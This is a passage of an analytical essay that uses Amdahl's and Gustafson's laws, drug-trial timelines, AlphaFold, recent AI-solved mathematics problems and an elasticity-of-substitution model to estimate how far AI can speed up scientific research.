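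Ethics committees, journals and regulators also make people wait, often while an application or manuscript sits in a queue. Researchers can overlap some of these waits with other work by applying early. Otherwise the wait changes only when the institution changes, which tends to happen slowly. In China, according to *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China*, the median review time for new drugs from abroad fell by about a fifth, from 532 days in 2010–2017 to 427 days in 2018–2025.

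Institutions can also become slower. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) describes a study in which Hediger and colleagues measured how long new drugs took to get from the first human test to coverage by insurers. In France, the median time rose from 9.8 years in 2014–2017 to 12.2 years in 2021–2024, largely because reimbursement decisions took longer.

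| Why the step is slow | Can people overlap it with other work? | Can money shorten it? | Over one year | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs an earlier result | Partly, by acting on early results | Sometimes, at a steep price | Mostly fixed | Still limits the number of rounds |
| A process takes its own time | Yes, with independent processes | No | Fixed | Changes if researchers find a substitute |
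| Equipment, samples or patients are scarce | Only as far as capacity allows | Usually | Partly fixed | Mostly removable |
| Rules and institutions impose a wait | Often, by applying early | Rarely | Mostly fixed | Open to reform, for better or worse |

The cap on speedup can depend heavily on the time horizon. If slow steps take 40 percent of a project's time, the cap is 2.5x. But perhaps only 10 percent of the project's time is spent waiting for animals to grow, and queues and approvals take 15 percent each. A laboratory that wants results this year is limited to 2.5x. If building the missing equipment and reforming the approvals takes fifteen years, the same kind of project could then go up to ten times faster. Amdahl's formula is correct at both dates, but the serial fraction s has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1.

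### One project or many

A trial that follows every patient for three years cannot take less than three years. If there are enough patients and doctors, thirty such trials can run at the same time. A field can thus raise its throughput (the number of projects finished per year) thirtyfold without reducing the latency of any one trial.

Latency matters most when projects build on one another, a concern in Amodei's doubts about achieving a century of progress in one year. In twenty years, a field can run six successive rounds of three-year trials, with as many trials in each round as it can staff.

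Testing more drugs in parallel would raise the number approved each year without getting any single drug to patients sooner. The study by Hediger and colleagues covered 519 drugs that US regulators approved from 2014 to 2024, or about 47 a year, and the median time from first human test to coverage was 9.3 years. Multiplying the two gives roughly 440 drugs in the pipeline at any time that will eventually succeed. If companies doubled the number of equally good candidates, and the trials to test them, the country would in time get 94 new drugs a year, but most of the extra drugs would take about nine years to arrive.

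Steps within a single project can also run in parallel, and the finishing date then depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. For example, a project might need a 12-month animal study and a 6-month analysis of existing patient data before the team can spend two months writing up. If the study and the analysis start on the same day, the project takes 14 months. It still takes 14 months if AI reduces the analysis to an afternoon, because the team has to wait for the animal study.

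Amdahl's formula gives the wrong answer if someone applies it to the total work and ignores the overlap. The three steps contain 20 months of work, of which the analysis is 30 percent, so the formula would predict a 1.43x speedup from making the analysis instantaneous, but the true speedup is 1x because of the overlap. The analyst does gain almost six months for other projects, so the laboratory's throughput may rise.

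The critical path can also shift. If the team shortens the animal study to four months, the six-month analysis becomes the longer branch and the project takes eight months. Faster analysis would then shorten the project, to six months if the analysis were instantaneous.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can affect latency and throughput very differently. An experiment might need ten hours of cell growth and two hours of handling, after which the plates sit for twelve hours until a technician returns in the morning. A robot that works through the night cuts the cycle from 24 hours to 12. Even with instantaneous handling, the cycle could not fall below ten hours. If the technician could manage five experiments per cycle and the robot manages fifty, the number of experiments per day rises twentyfold, while each one goes only twice as fast.

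Whether laboratories gain much from automation depends on what was holding them back. The blogger qbilius, in *Research planner for biology*, agrees that machines could take over chores such as removing overnight cultures from incubators and running centrifuges, but considers graduate students cheaper and far more versatile. qbilius sees poor planning and troubleshooting as the main problem, since a fast robot is of little use if the experiment has a critical flaw. This is one person's judgement, unsupported by measurements. If it is right, AI that plans well would help more than robots that only move liquids.

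Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI and runs robotic laboratories, reports that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to arrive at a preclinical candidate, a molecule good enough for the formal safety tests that precede human trials. It puts the traditional time for this whole stage of research at 2.5 to 4 years. The speedup is between 1.7x and 4x, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares. The company makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme, so part of the gain may come from doing fewer experiments rather than faster ones. The figures do not separate the robots' contribution from that of the design software, and the comparison with traditional research is the company's own.

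### How long a drug takes

After laboratory work and animal tests, a new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients. The regulator then reviews the results.

Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, estimated the average length of each stage for a US government model of development costs. The non-clinical stage takes 31.2 months and includes early research, improving the molecule, testing it in animals and getting permission to start human trials. Phase 1 takes 27.8 months, phase 2 takes 34.0 and phase 3 takes 38.0. Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds 16.2 months, including the time companies spend answering the agency's questions.

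These stages would last 147 months, or more than twelve years, if companies ran them one after another. But companies already overlap them. Sertkaya and Berger estimated from the overlap in an earlier study that phase 2 starts on average 16.6 months after phase 1 does, when the first safety results are in. By the same method, phase 3 starts 27.2 months after phase 2 does, and companies apply for approval 25.9 months after phase 3 starts. With these overlaps, the whole process takes 117 months, just under ten years.

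The table starts from those 117 months and adds one change at a time. All figures are in months.

| Scenario | Non-clinical | Start of phase 1 to phase 2 | Start of phase 2 to phase 3 | Start of phase 3 to application | FDA review | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 31.2 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 117.1 | 1x |
| Non-clinical stage takes no time | 0 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 85.9 | 1.4x |
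| Phases 2 and 3 also start halfway through the phase before | 0 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 73.0 | 1.6x |
| Follow-up in phase 3 also falls from 52 weeks to 12 | 0 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 63.8 | 1.8x |

The second row is a generous estimate of AI's effect, since it assumes even animal tests and permission to start trials take no time. If AI only halved the length of the non-clinical stage, the speedup would be 1.15x.

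The result depends on where the timeline starts. Sertkaya and Berger count from the synthesis of the compound, although they also list some earlier research under the same stage. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives about six years for discovery, two to three for preclinical work, four to seven for trials and 6 to 12 months for review. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the total is almost 15 years. Instantaneous discovery would then give a speedup of 1.7x, and removing the preclinical work too would give 2.4x. These gains are larger, but still far below tenfold.

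Overlapping the phases more is risky because only about 36 percent of drugs in phase 2 go on to phase 3, and a set of phase 3 trials costs around $89 million. A company that starts phase 3 halfway through phase 2 will often be recruiting hundreds of patients for a drug that is about to fail. Like the laboratory that tests every dose at once, it pays for experiments it may not need.

The numbers in the last row come from Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Its phase 2 trial measured lung capacity after 12 weeks, while its phase 3 trial treats patients for 52. Over the 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20 in the placebo group. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups. Following phase 3 patients for only 12 weeks would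 save nine months, but it would not show whether the benefit lasts a year.

For some drugs, the FDA grants accelerated approval based on an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs with accelerated approval complete their clinical development about three years sooner. Taking three years off the third row of the table, instead of nine months, would leave 37 months and a speedup of 3.2x. That speedup is probably too high, because some of the three years may come from the same overlap of phases that the row already includes, and drugs that qualify for accelerated approval differ from those that don't.

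Expedited regulatory routes have not made drugs in general arrive sooner. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets*, reports US figures from a study by Hediger and colleagues. Drugs with at least one expedited route, such as priority review or accelerated approval, took a median of 8.93 years in 2014–2017, compared with 9.17 years for standard drugs. In 2021–2024 they took 9.35 years, slightly longer than the 9.22 years for standard drugs. In all four countries studied, clinical development took longer than regulatory and reimbursement reviews, so a faster review can shorten only a small part of the total.

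In February 2026 the FDA reduced its default requirement for approval from two main trials to one. If a company would have run its two phase 3 trials side by side, dropping one saves money and requires fewer patients but does little to shorten the critical path. It saves more time if both trials would have recruited from the same small group of patients. Cancer drugs, which the FDA has often approved on a single trial, took a median of 7.9 years in the United States, and the researchers think the single trial may be one reason. The FDA's change is too recent to show up in these kinds of figures.

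### What AI-designed drugs have saved so far

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few have reached trials, and that one prominent candidate, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, did not get beyond an early trial.

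Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is the closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the startup Nimbus found it with physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Its trials took years. Nimbus sold it to the drug company Takeda in December 2022, according to BioPharma Dive, after declaring success in phase 2. Takeda announced successful phase 3 results in December 2025, and the FDA decision is expected a little over four years after the sale.

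Rentosertib is a clearer case, since Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company identified the protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost eleven years later. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that AI usually accelerates the work up to the preclinical candidate, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". By Insilico's general figures, AI saves one to three years in reaching that candidate. Without that saving, the same drug would have taken roughly 12 to 14 years, so the speedup from AI is about 1.1x to 1.3x.

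The remaining schedule shows what that traffic consists of. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the phase 3 trial had received the drug. From then until the hoped-for approval is 48 months:

- The company expects to need 26 months to enrol 320 patients.
- The last patient's treatment then takes 12 months.
- Preparing the results takes about one month, and the application another three.
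- The regulator's review takes six months.

Recruitment thus takes up more than half of the time, over twice as long as the treatment. The trial will need about 50 sites, so the plan is for each site to recruit an average of one patient every four months. If doubling the number of sites doubled the recruitment rate, approval would come 13 months sooner, which is about the low estimate of the time AI saved in discovery. But idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is uncommon, so the extra sites might find fewer patients than the first 50.

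## The reply that research grows to fill the capacity

A company that designs drugs faster still has to wait for its trials, but it can also work on diseases that it would otherwise have left alone. Amdahl's law leaves out this extra work because it follows one fixed project from start to finish. People who reply with Gustafson's law look instead at how much research a team can do in the time it has. Their argument has four premises:

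1. Researchers have a fixed amount of time, not a fixed project.
2. Cheap thinking makes research worthwhile that nobody would otherwise have begun.
3. This added research needs little more of the slow steps.
4. It is worth about as much as the research people did before.

If all four hold, the value of a year's research grows roughly in proportion to the amount of AI labour, without a cap, even if no existing project finishes sooner.

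The first premise comes from Gustafson, whose colleagues at Sandia reached speedups above 1,000 by enlarging their problems. It fits much of academic research, where a three-year grant tends to produce three years of work whatever tools the team has. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue for the second premise in *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay. They expect demand for science to grow as AI makes it cheaper, and call that demand practically limitless, because new advances have always opened up new areas to study.

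One participant in an online debate about automating AI research called Amdahl arguments a trap, because people forget that more resources make new problems practical as well as speeding up work on old ones. The same person accepted the Amdahl argument for the case they were discussing, where AI still needed human help with some tasks, and thought Gustafson's law would matter once AI had automated a whole field. But Gustafson's law can apply to a partly automated field if the added work needs little human help, and it can fail in a fully automated one if every new idea needs a slow experiment.

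### How much slow work the added research needs

Suppose a genetics team spends 10 weeks collecting and sequencing blood samples, then 40 weeks searching the data for genes linked to one disease. AI makes the search 100 times faster, so the team could study 100 diseases in the same 40 weeks. The programme still takes 50 weeks if the team can use one set of samples for every disease. But if each disease needs its own samples, and the team can process only one set at a time, collecting and sequencing alone take 1,000 weeks.

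A single formula covers both cases and those in between. Let s be the slow share of the original project, here 0.2, and let N be the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The team does N times as much of the accelerated work, which requires N^a times as much of the slow work. Without AI, the enlarged programme would take s·N^a + (1 − s)N, measured in lengths of the original project. With AI it takes s·N^a + (1 − s). Dividing one by the other gives:

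speedup = (s·N^a + (1 − s)N) / (s·N^a + (1 − s))

When a is 0, the slow work does not grow and the formula becomes Gustafson's, s + (1 − s)N. The programme then takes as long as the original project did, so s and Gustafson's s' are the same number. When a is 1, the slow work grows as fast as everything else, and dividing the numerator and denominator by N gives Amdahl's formula.

| a | Sets of samples for 100 diseases | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI | Speedup at N = 100 | Speedup at N = 10,000 |
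|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,010 | 50 | 80.2x | 8,000x |
| 0.25 | about 3 | 4,032 | 72 | 56.3x | 2,858x |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4,100 | 140 | 29.3x | 386x |
| 0.75 | about 32 | 4,316 | 356 | 12.1x | 40.8x |
| 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,040 | 4.8x | 5.0x |

Even a modest need for extra samples removes much of the gain, but the speedup has no ceiling unless a is 1. Schryen (2022), in *Speedup and efficiency of computational parallelization*, worked out the limits for a general model that includes this formula. For a between 0 and 1, the speedup eventually grows in proportion to N^(1 − a), so at a = 0.5 a hundredfold increase in N raises the speedup about tenfold.

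If a is above 1, the speedup eventually falls back towards 1. This could happen if AI designed 100 times as many drugs and a laboratory had to test every pair for dangerous interactions. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs, so a is about 2. With s = 0.2, the speedup is then only 1.04x.

Schryen notes that models of parallel computing rarely include growth in the serial work. More often they vary how fast the parallel work grows, as Sun and Chen's formula and *Integrating Amdahl-like Laws and Divisible Load Theory* (2019) do. The genetics team could follow that pattern by studying only ten diseases with its single set of samples. This would take 410 weeks without AI and 14 with it, again a speedup of 29.3x. The programme with ten sets of samples and 100 diseases has the same speedup but takes 140 weeks. Scaled speedup depends only on the ratio of slow to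 accelerated work, so it does not measure how much the team achieves or when it finishes.

We can estimate the exponent a for a real programme by comparing how much each kind of work has grown. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) quotes an example from Microsoft. With supercomputing alone, researchers could look at perhaps 1,000 candidates, but when AI first screened out the poor ones, they could look at 32.5 million in 80 hours, or 32,500 times as many. If a laboratory then made and tested the same number of finalists as before, a would be 0. If it made and tested ten times as many, a would be about 0.22, because 32,500 raised to that power is about 10.

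Money can partly offset a high exponent when the slow work can run in parallel. A genetics team with ten sequencing machines could process ten sets of samples at once in ten weeks.

### The worth of the added work

With a = 0.22 and s = 0.2, the screening programme has a speedup of about 9,300x. Nearly all of this comes from candidates that the AI looked at and rejected. The laboratory ends up with ten times as many tested candidates, which are worth ten times as much only if they are as good as the earlier ones. (They could be better, since the AI chose them from a much larger pool.)

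Scaled speedup measures the amount of work done, but the value of each additional project usually falls because people tend to start with the most valuable ones. Suppose studying the second most important disease on the genetics team's list is worth half as much as studying the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Studying all 100 is then worth only 5.2 times as much as studying the first. If the value instead halved with each disease, studying all 100 would be worth less than twice as much as studying the first.

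Falling value also narrows the gap between Gustafson's case and Amdahl's. With reusable samples, the team studies 100 diseases in 50 weeks. With separate samples, each disease takes 10.4 weeks, so the team finishes only four. Reusable samples therefore allow 25 times as many studies. But if the second study is again worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the 100 studies are together worth 5.2 times the first study and the four are worth 2.1 times, so the total value is only 2.5 times as high.

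In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that an economy with twice as much of every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods. Two research teams could also make the same discovery, but the second copy would be mostly worthless. A hundred times as many AI researchers therefore need a hundred times as many different things to do.

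The problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős show how uneven the value of research can be. According to Scientific American, solutions to the more obscure ones are rarely worth submitting to a journal, and later papers rarely cite them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of Erdős problems, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating the list. Bloom still saw a use for solving the obscure problems, because the ones that remained would show where mathematical knowledge ends.

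Value does not have to fall, however. Results on 100 diseases might show that one gene is involved in 30 of them, which no study of a single disease would have shown. A large collection of data can also help people with many different questions, as the collection of known protein structures has.

### Protein structures

Biologists want to know a protein's three-dimensional structure because it helps explain what the protein does. One way to find it is x-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein and measure how it scatters x-rays. Griffin and colleagues say that one such experiment costs about $100,000, depending on the protein, and can take years. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the structure from the sequence of the protein's building blocks, and a free database now holds 200 million of its predictions.

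At $100,000 each, 200 million crystallography experiments would cost $20 trillion. No laboratory would have attempted that, so the database is a clear example of research that became worthwhile only when it became cheap. It also needed few additional slow steps. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had determined over decades, and each prediction after that required computing time but no new crystal. The old experiments could be reused for every new protein, like the single set of blood samples.

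But the $20 trillion figure, like a scaled speedup, measures the work that people would have had to do without AI, not what the database is worth. Many of the proteins come from organisms that few biologists study. The structures are also predicted rather than measured, so a laboratory that relies on a fine detail may still want to check it.

The predictions have been useful in later work. Griffin and colleagues describe AlphaProteo, an AI system for designing proteins, which learned from more than 100 million AlphaFold structures as well as experimental ones. They expect AI simulations to guide experiments more often than replace them. A related system, AlphaMissense, assessed all 71 million possible single-letter changes in human DNA that alter a protein. It classed 57 percent as likely benign and 32 percent as likely harmful. The likely harmful group contains about 23 million changes,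 far too many to test, but laboratories can start with those most likely to cause disease instead of choosing almost blindly.

None of this shortens a clinical trial, and finding a protein's structure is only one part of drug discovery. So although AlphaFold supports the claim that reducing the effort that thinking takes creates a lot of new work with few new experiments, it is much weaker evidence that biology as a whole has sped up by a similar factor.

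### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has almost no experiments, so it lacks the slow steps that matter most in biology. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is arguably the most famous problem in mathematics.

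This count is closer to a fixed-size speedup than to research growing to fill the capacity, because mathematicians had wanted answers to these problems for a long time and AI delivered them sooner. The rate rose at least about seventyfold, from at most 31 solutions in 34 years to 32 in half a year. In Amdahl's formula, a speedup of 70x requires a slow share of no more than 1.4 percent. Duraisamy's cap of 10x for pure mathematics was therefore too low for solving well-known problems. The pace on this list cannot last, if only because it would use up the 68 remaining problems in about a year.

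Gustafson's reply is about the work beyond such a list. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Of the 372, the model fully solved 63 percent and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. A mathematician who expected to spend months or years on each problem, and to make no progress on ten out of eleven, would never begin such a programme, but it is cheap at a few hundred dollars a result.

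The results differ greatly in value. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 372 among the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as most important, and consider at least three worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Ninety important results is a large number for one release, and the less important ones did not prevent OpenAI from obtaining them.

Several slow steps remain, most obviously checking. Forty-two percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem, and four days after the release nobody had done this for the collection. This check can be much shorter than reading the proof. One 199-page paper shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them,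 and its formal statement is nine lines long. For the roughly 216 results without a complete Lean proof, someone has to read the argument or formalise it. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, notes that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 others within a day.

Human understanding is much harder to speed up. Grossman once asked a specialist in an obscure area how many people in the world could understand her work, and the answer was 20 or 30. Suppose such a field has 25 members who can each study four difficult papers a year, or 100 readings in total. If the field produces 50 papers a year, each one gets two careful readers on average. If AI raises output to 500 papers, at least 400 of them get none.

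Whether this matters depends on whether mathematics is meant to produce theorems or human understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the product is understanding, and that theorems and proofs were always by-products. On that view, each new theorem needs slow human study, so a is close to 1 and Amdahl's cap applies again. If theorems are the product, a is close to 0 wherever a computer can check the proof.

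Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects the 372 results to have practical uses if and when mathematicians understand the ideas in all of them, though in October he knew of no direct uses. He says people could instead leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI. To some extent AI has already built on the new results without needing people to study them first. OpenAI's proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function.

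People also chose the questions. Mathematicians had accumulated the 4,000 problems over many years, and stating a problem well can take work. Bloom had to choose the most sensible version when Erdős had left a problem ambiguous. If AI solves problems faster than people can pose good ones, finding questions will become a larger part of the work, unless AI does that too.

### Routine work or exploration

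Liang accepts that Gustafson's law applies to AI-assisted work but argues that it increases the wrong kind of work. According to Liang, AI agents let people tackle more routine problems in the same time, which scales up the exploitation of existing knowledge but leaves exploration as slow as before. In terms of the exponent, novel research has a = 1 because every added piece contains the same share of decisions that only a person can make. Only routine research, which has almost no such decisions, can have an a close to 0.

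The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this view. The Riemann hypothesis was not routine in any ordinary sense. AI also did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, a task that might suit brute force. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was 21 percent.

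The methods fit Liang's picture better than the results do. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that a trick he had used in several papers appears in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative", though one could equally call them exploitation, since the trick already existed. But if exploiting known ideas is enough to prove what another contributor, Tim Santens, had considered complete science fiction, the limit on exploration restricts research much less than Liang's argument suggests.

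In the March 2026 paper, Liang made an exception for fields with formal verification, such as mathematics, where AI might explore without human input. Liang also wrote that output nobody comprehends is noise, which doesn't fit well with proofs that a computer has checked and other papers already use. The results don't show whether AI can also find the questions and concepts that start a new field, because solving old problems does not test that.

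In fields that depend on experiments, the evidence is mixed. Bianchini and colleagues measured how often papers introduced a term that later papers reused. After adjusting for differences such as the authors' affiliations and earlier citations, they estimated a probability of about 5 percent for papers that used neither AI nor supercomputing, 7 to 8 percent for papers that used one of them, and 16 percent for papers that used both. This suggests that not all of the added capacity goes to routine work. But stronger research groups may adopt these tools earlier, and a new term does not always represent a new idea.

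*AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 41 million papers that points the other way. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5 percent. If those papers crowd into the same areas, the total value of the research will grow by less than the number of papers. The two findings are compatible, because AI could help some groups explore while drawing many others towards topics that already have plenty of data.

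Experimental fields also lack a quick equivalent of Lean. A biologist usually tests a new hypothesis with an experiment, which is part of the slow work. If AI proposes 100 times as many hypotheses and each one needs its own experiment, *a* is 1 however original the hypotheses are. Gustafson's law can apply there only if one experiment can test many hypotheses, or if AI can reject most of them without an experiment.

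## Between the two laws: when one kind of work can replace another

When AI rejects weak hypotheses before anyone tests them, desk work replaces laboratory work. Amdahl's formula has no term for this replacement, and Gustafson's scaled speedup does not measure what the new mix of work is worth. Amdahl's law is a special case of a formula from economics with one extra number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another.

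### Putting a value on a mix of work

A production function is a rule for calculating the value of a result from the amount of each kind of work that went into it. Suppose a machine learning researcher divides her week between writing code and everything else, such as choosing questions, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. With a production function, we could calculate how much more her research would be worth if she wrote twice as much code and did the same amount of everything else.

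How much AI coding speeds up research depends on whether extra code can make up for the other work. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrates the extremes with left shoes, which are useless without right shoes, and butter, which can replace margarine almost completely. Research probably lies in between. A researcher with plenty of code and little time to think can try five versions of an idea instead of working out which is best, but she still has to come up with the idea.

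An elasticity of σ means that if coding becomes 1 percent faster relative to other work, a researcher who divides her time well raises the ratio of code to other work by σ percent. If σ = 0, she doesn't change the ratio. If σ = 1, the ratio rises in proportion to coding's relative speed, so she spends the same share of her time on code as before. If σ is above 1, she spends a larger share of her time on code than before.

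Economists usually assume that σ is the same for every mix of work, which leads to this production function:

value = [β·c^ρ + (1 − β)·r^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here c is the amount of code and r is the amount of everything else, both relative to their pre-AI amounts, and β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where it is replaced by its limit, c^β·r^(1 − β). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same form for computing power and human thought.

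Now let AI make coding g times faster, and let t be the share of time the researcher spends on it. Then c is g·t/β and r is (1 − t)/(1 − β). The value is highest when she can gain nothing by moving another minute from one kind of work to the other, which happens when

t/(1 − t) = [β/(1 − β)]·g^(σ − 1)

Putting this division of time into the production function gives the researcher uplift, U, the factor by which AI raises the value of what a researcher produces in a given time:

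U = [β·g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the same result, and Kwa applies it to the growth of code output at Anthropic.

With σ = 0, the formula becomes 1/((1 − β) + β/g), which is Amdahl's formula with 1 − β as the serial fraction and g as the number of processors. As σ approaches 1, U approaches g^β, which grows without limit as g increases. A tenfold increase in g then always multiplies U by the same factor. If σ is infinite, the researcher does only coding, and U equals g.

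The table shows a researcher who spent half her time coding (β = 0.5) and now codes eight times faster (g = 8).

| σ | Time now spent coding | Code, relative to before | Other work, relative to before | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.78x | 1.78x | 1.78x |
| 0.5 | 26% | 4.18x | 1.48x | 2.18x |
| 1 | 50% | 8x | 1x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 89% | 14.2x | 0.22x | 4.5x |

With σ = 0, she puts most of the saved time into other work, because more code would be useless without more of that work. With σ = 2, she does less than a quarter of the thinking and reading she did before, yet her research is worth 4.5 times as much. That is hard to believe of research as a whole, though it might be true of a narrow task such as tuning a program by trial and error.

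U measures value per week of a researcher's time, so it is closer to throughput than to latency and can rise even if no single project finishes sooner.

### How substitution raises the cap

For any σ below 1, the term g^(σ − 1) shrinks towards zero as AI gets faster. What remains is the cap:

maximum U = (1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is Amdahl's cap, 1/(1 − β), raised to the power 1/(1 − σ).

| Share of time on accelerated work (β) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 or more |
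|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 2.5x | 4x | 16x | no cap |
| 80% | 5x | 8.5x | 25x | 625x | no cap |
| 90% | 10x | 22x | 100x | 10,000x | no cap |
| 95% | 20x | 54x | 400x | 160,000x | no cap |

If AI accelerates 90 percent of the work, the cap is 10x with σ = 0 and 100x with σ = 0.5. A better measurement of the slow share would rarely make as much difference. Correcting it from 10 percent to 8 percent raises Amdahl's cap only from 10x to 12.5x, and a cap of 100x would require a slow share of 1 percent. The value of σ may therefore matter more than whether slow steps take 10 or 20 percent of research time, but it is also harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI labour and human researchers.

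The cap of 100x is the product of two tenfold gains. The first is the entire gain under Amdahl's law: when AI does 90 percent of the work instantly, the researcher can spend all her time on the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds the same effect in an entire economy, where automation leaves a given number of workers with fewer tasks and more labour for each. The second gain comes from having an unlimited supply of code, analysis and whatever else AI has accelerated. This surplus adds nothing when σ = 0, but when σ = 0.5 it makes each piece of the remaining work ten times as valuable.

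Concentrating on the remaining work helps only if people can move their time there. An AI company cannot turn saved programming hours into computer chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster AI software could improve if thinking became unlimited while computing power stayed fixed. With equal weights on thinking and computing power, the cap is 2x at σ = 0.5 and 32x at σ = 0.83, half of the 4x and 64x in the table above. At σ = 0, unlimited thinking would add nothing.

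Tadepalli proves the cap for a model of AI research in which a fixed staff works alongside AI and β is the share of tasks that AI can do. In the model, AI labour needs computing power, which sets another limit. If a company has 100 researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 900 more, its research can speed up at most tenfold, whatever σ is. To get near a cap of 100x, it would need far more AI labour.

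Even without that limit, the caps in the table can be misleading about the near future. With β = 0.9 and the accelerated work going ten times faster, the uplift is 5.3x at σ = 0 and 6.8x at σ = 0.5. When that work goes a hundred times faster, the uplift is 9.2x and 27.7x, respectively. Reaching half of the 100x cap at σ = 0.5 would require the accelerated work to go about 470 times faster. Substitution therefore matters much more in arguments about very fast AI than in estimates of what moderately fast AI does.

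Those arguments also extrapolate the formula furthest. Forethought points out that economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas the cap describes an infinite supply of one kind of work. Cunningham gives a reason to expect σ to change as that supply grows. If someone found a way to turn lead into gold, gold might replace steel and bronze in many uses, but only once it was very cheap. The effects of a small fall in its price today would not show that it could replace them.

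### Amdahl's figure as a floor

Amdahl's figure is the least that researchers should gain if they can change their mix of work. Every value of U in the first table is at least 1.78x, the value for σ = 0. Writers usually quote Amdahl's figure as a ceiling. In Liang's comparison of AI agents to processors, for example, it is the maximum speedup that a given number of agents can provide.

For example, suppose that before AI, a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 20 on everything else. AI then makes coding eight times faster.

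If she keeps the old mix, coding takes 20/8 = 2.5 hours and the rest still takes 20, so she finishes the week's work in 22.5 hours. In a full 40 hours she could do 40/22.5 = 1.78 times as much of everything, which is the speedup Amdahl's law gives. She can always choose this option, so any other mix she chooses must be worth at least as much to her, and her uplift is at least 1.78x.

Suppose she keeps spending 20 hours on each kind of work. Without AI, her code would have taken 160 hours and the rest 20, a total of 180 hours. Dividing by the 40 hours she spends with AI gives 4.5x, which is Gustafson's scaled speedup for s' = 0.5 and N = 8.

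This is an upper limit on her uplift because she could have chosen the new mix of work before AI. In 40 hours, she could have done 40/180 of her new week's work, most of it code. She preferred an even split, so her old week must have been worth at least 40/180 of her new one. The new week is therefore worth at most 4.5 times as much as the old one.

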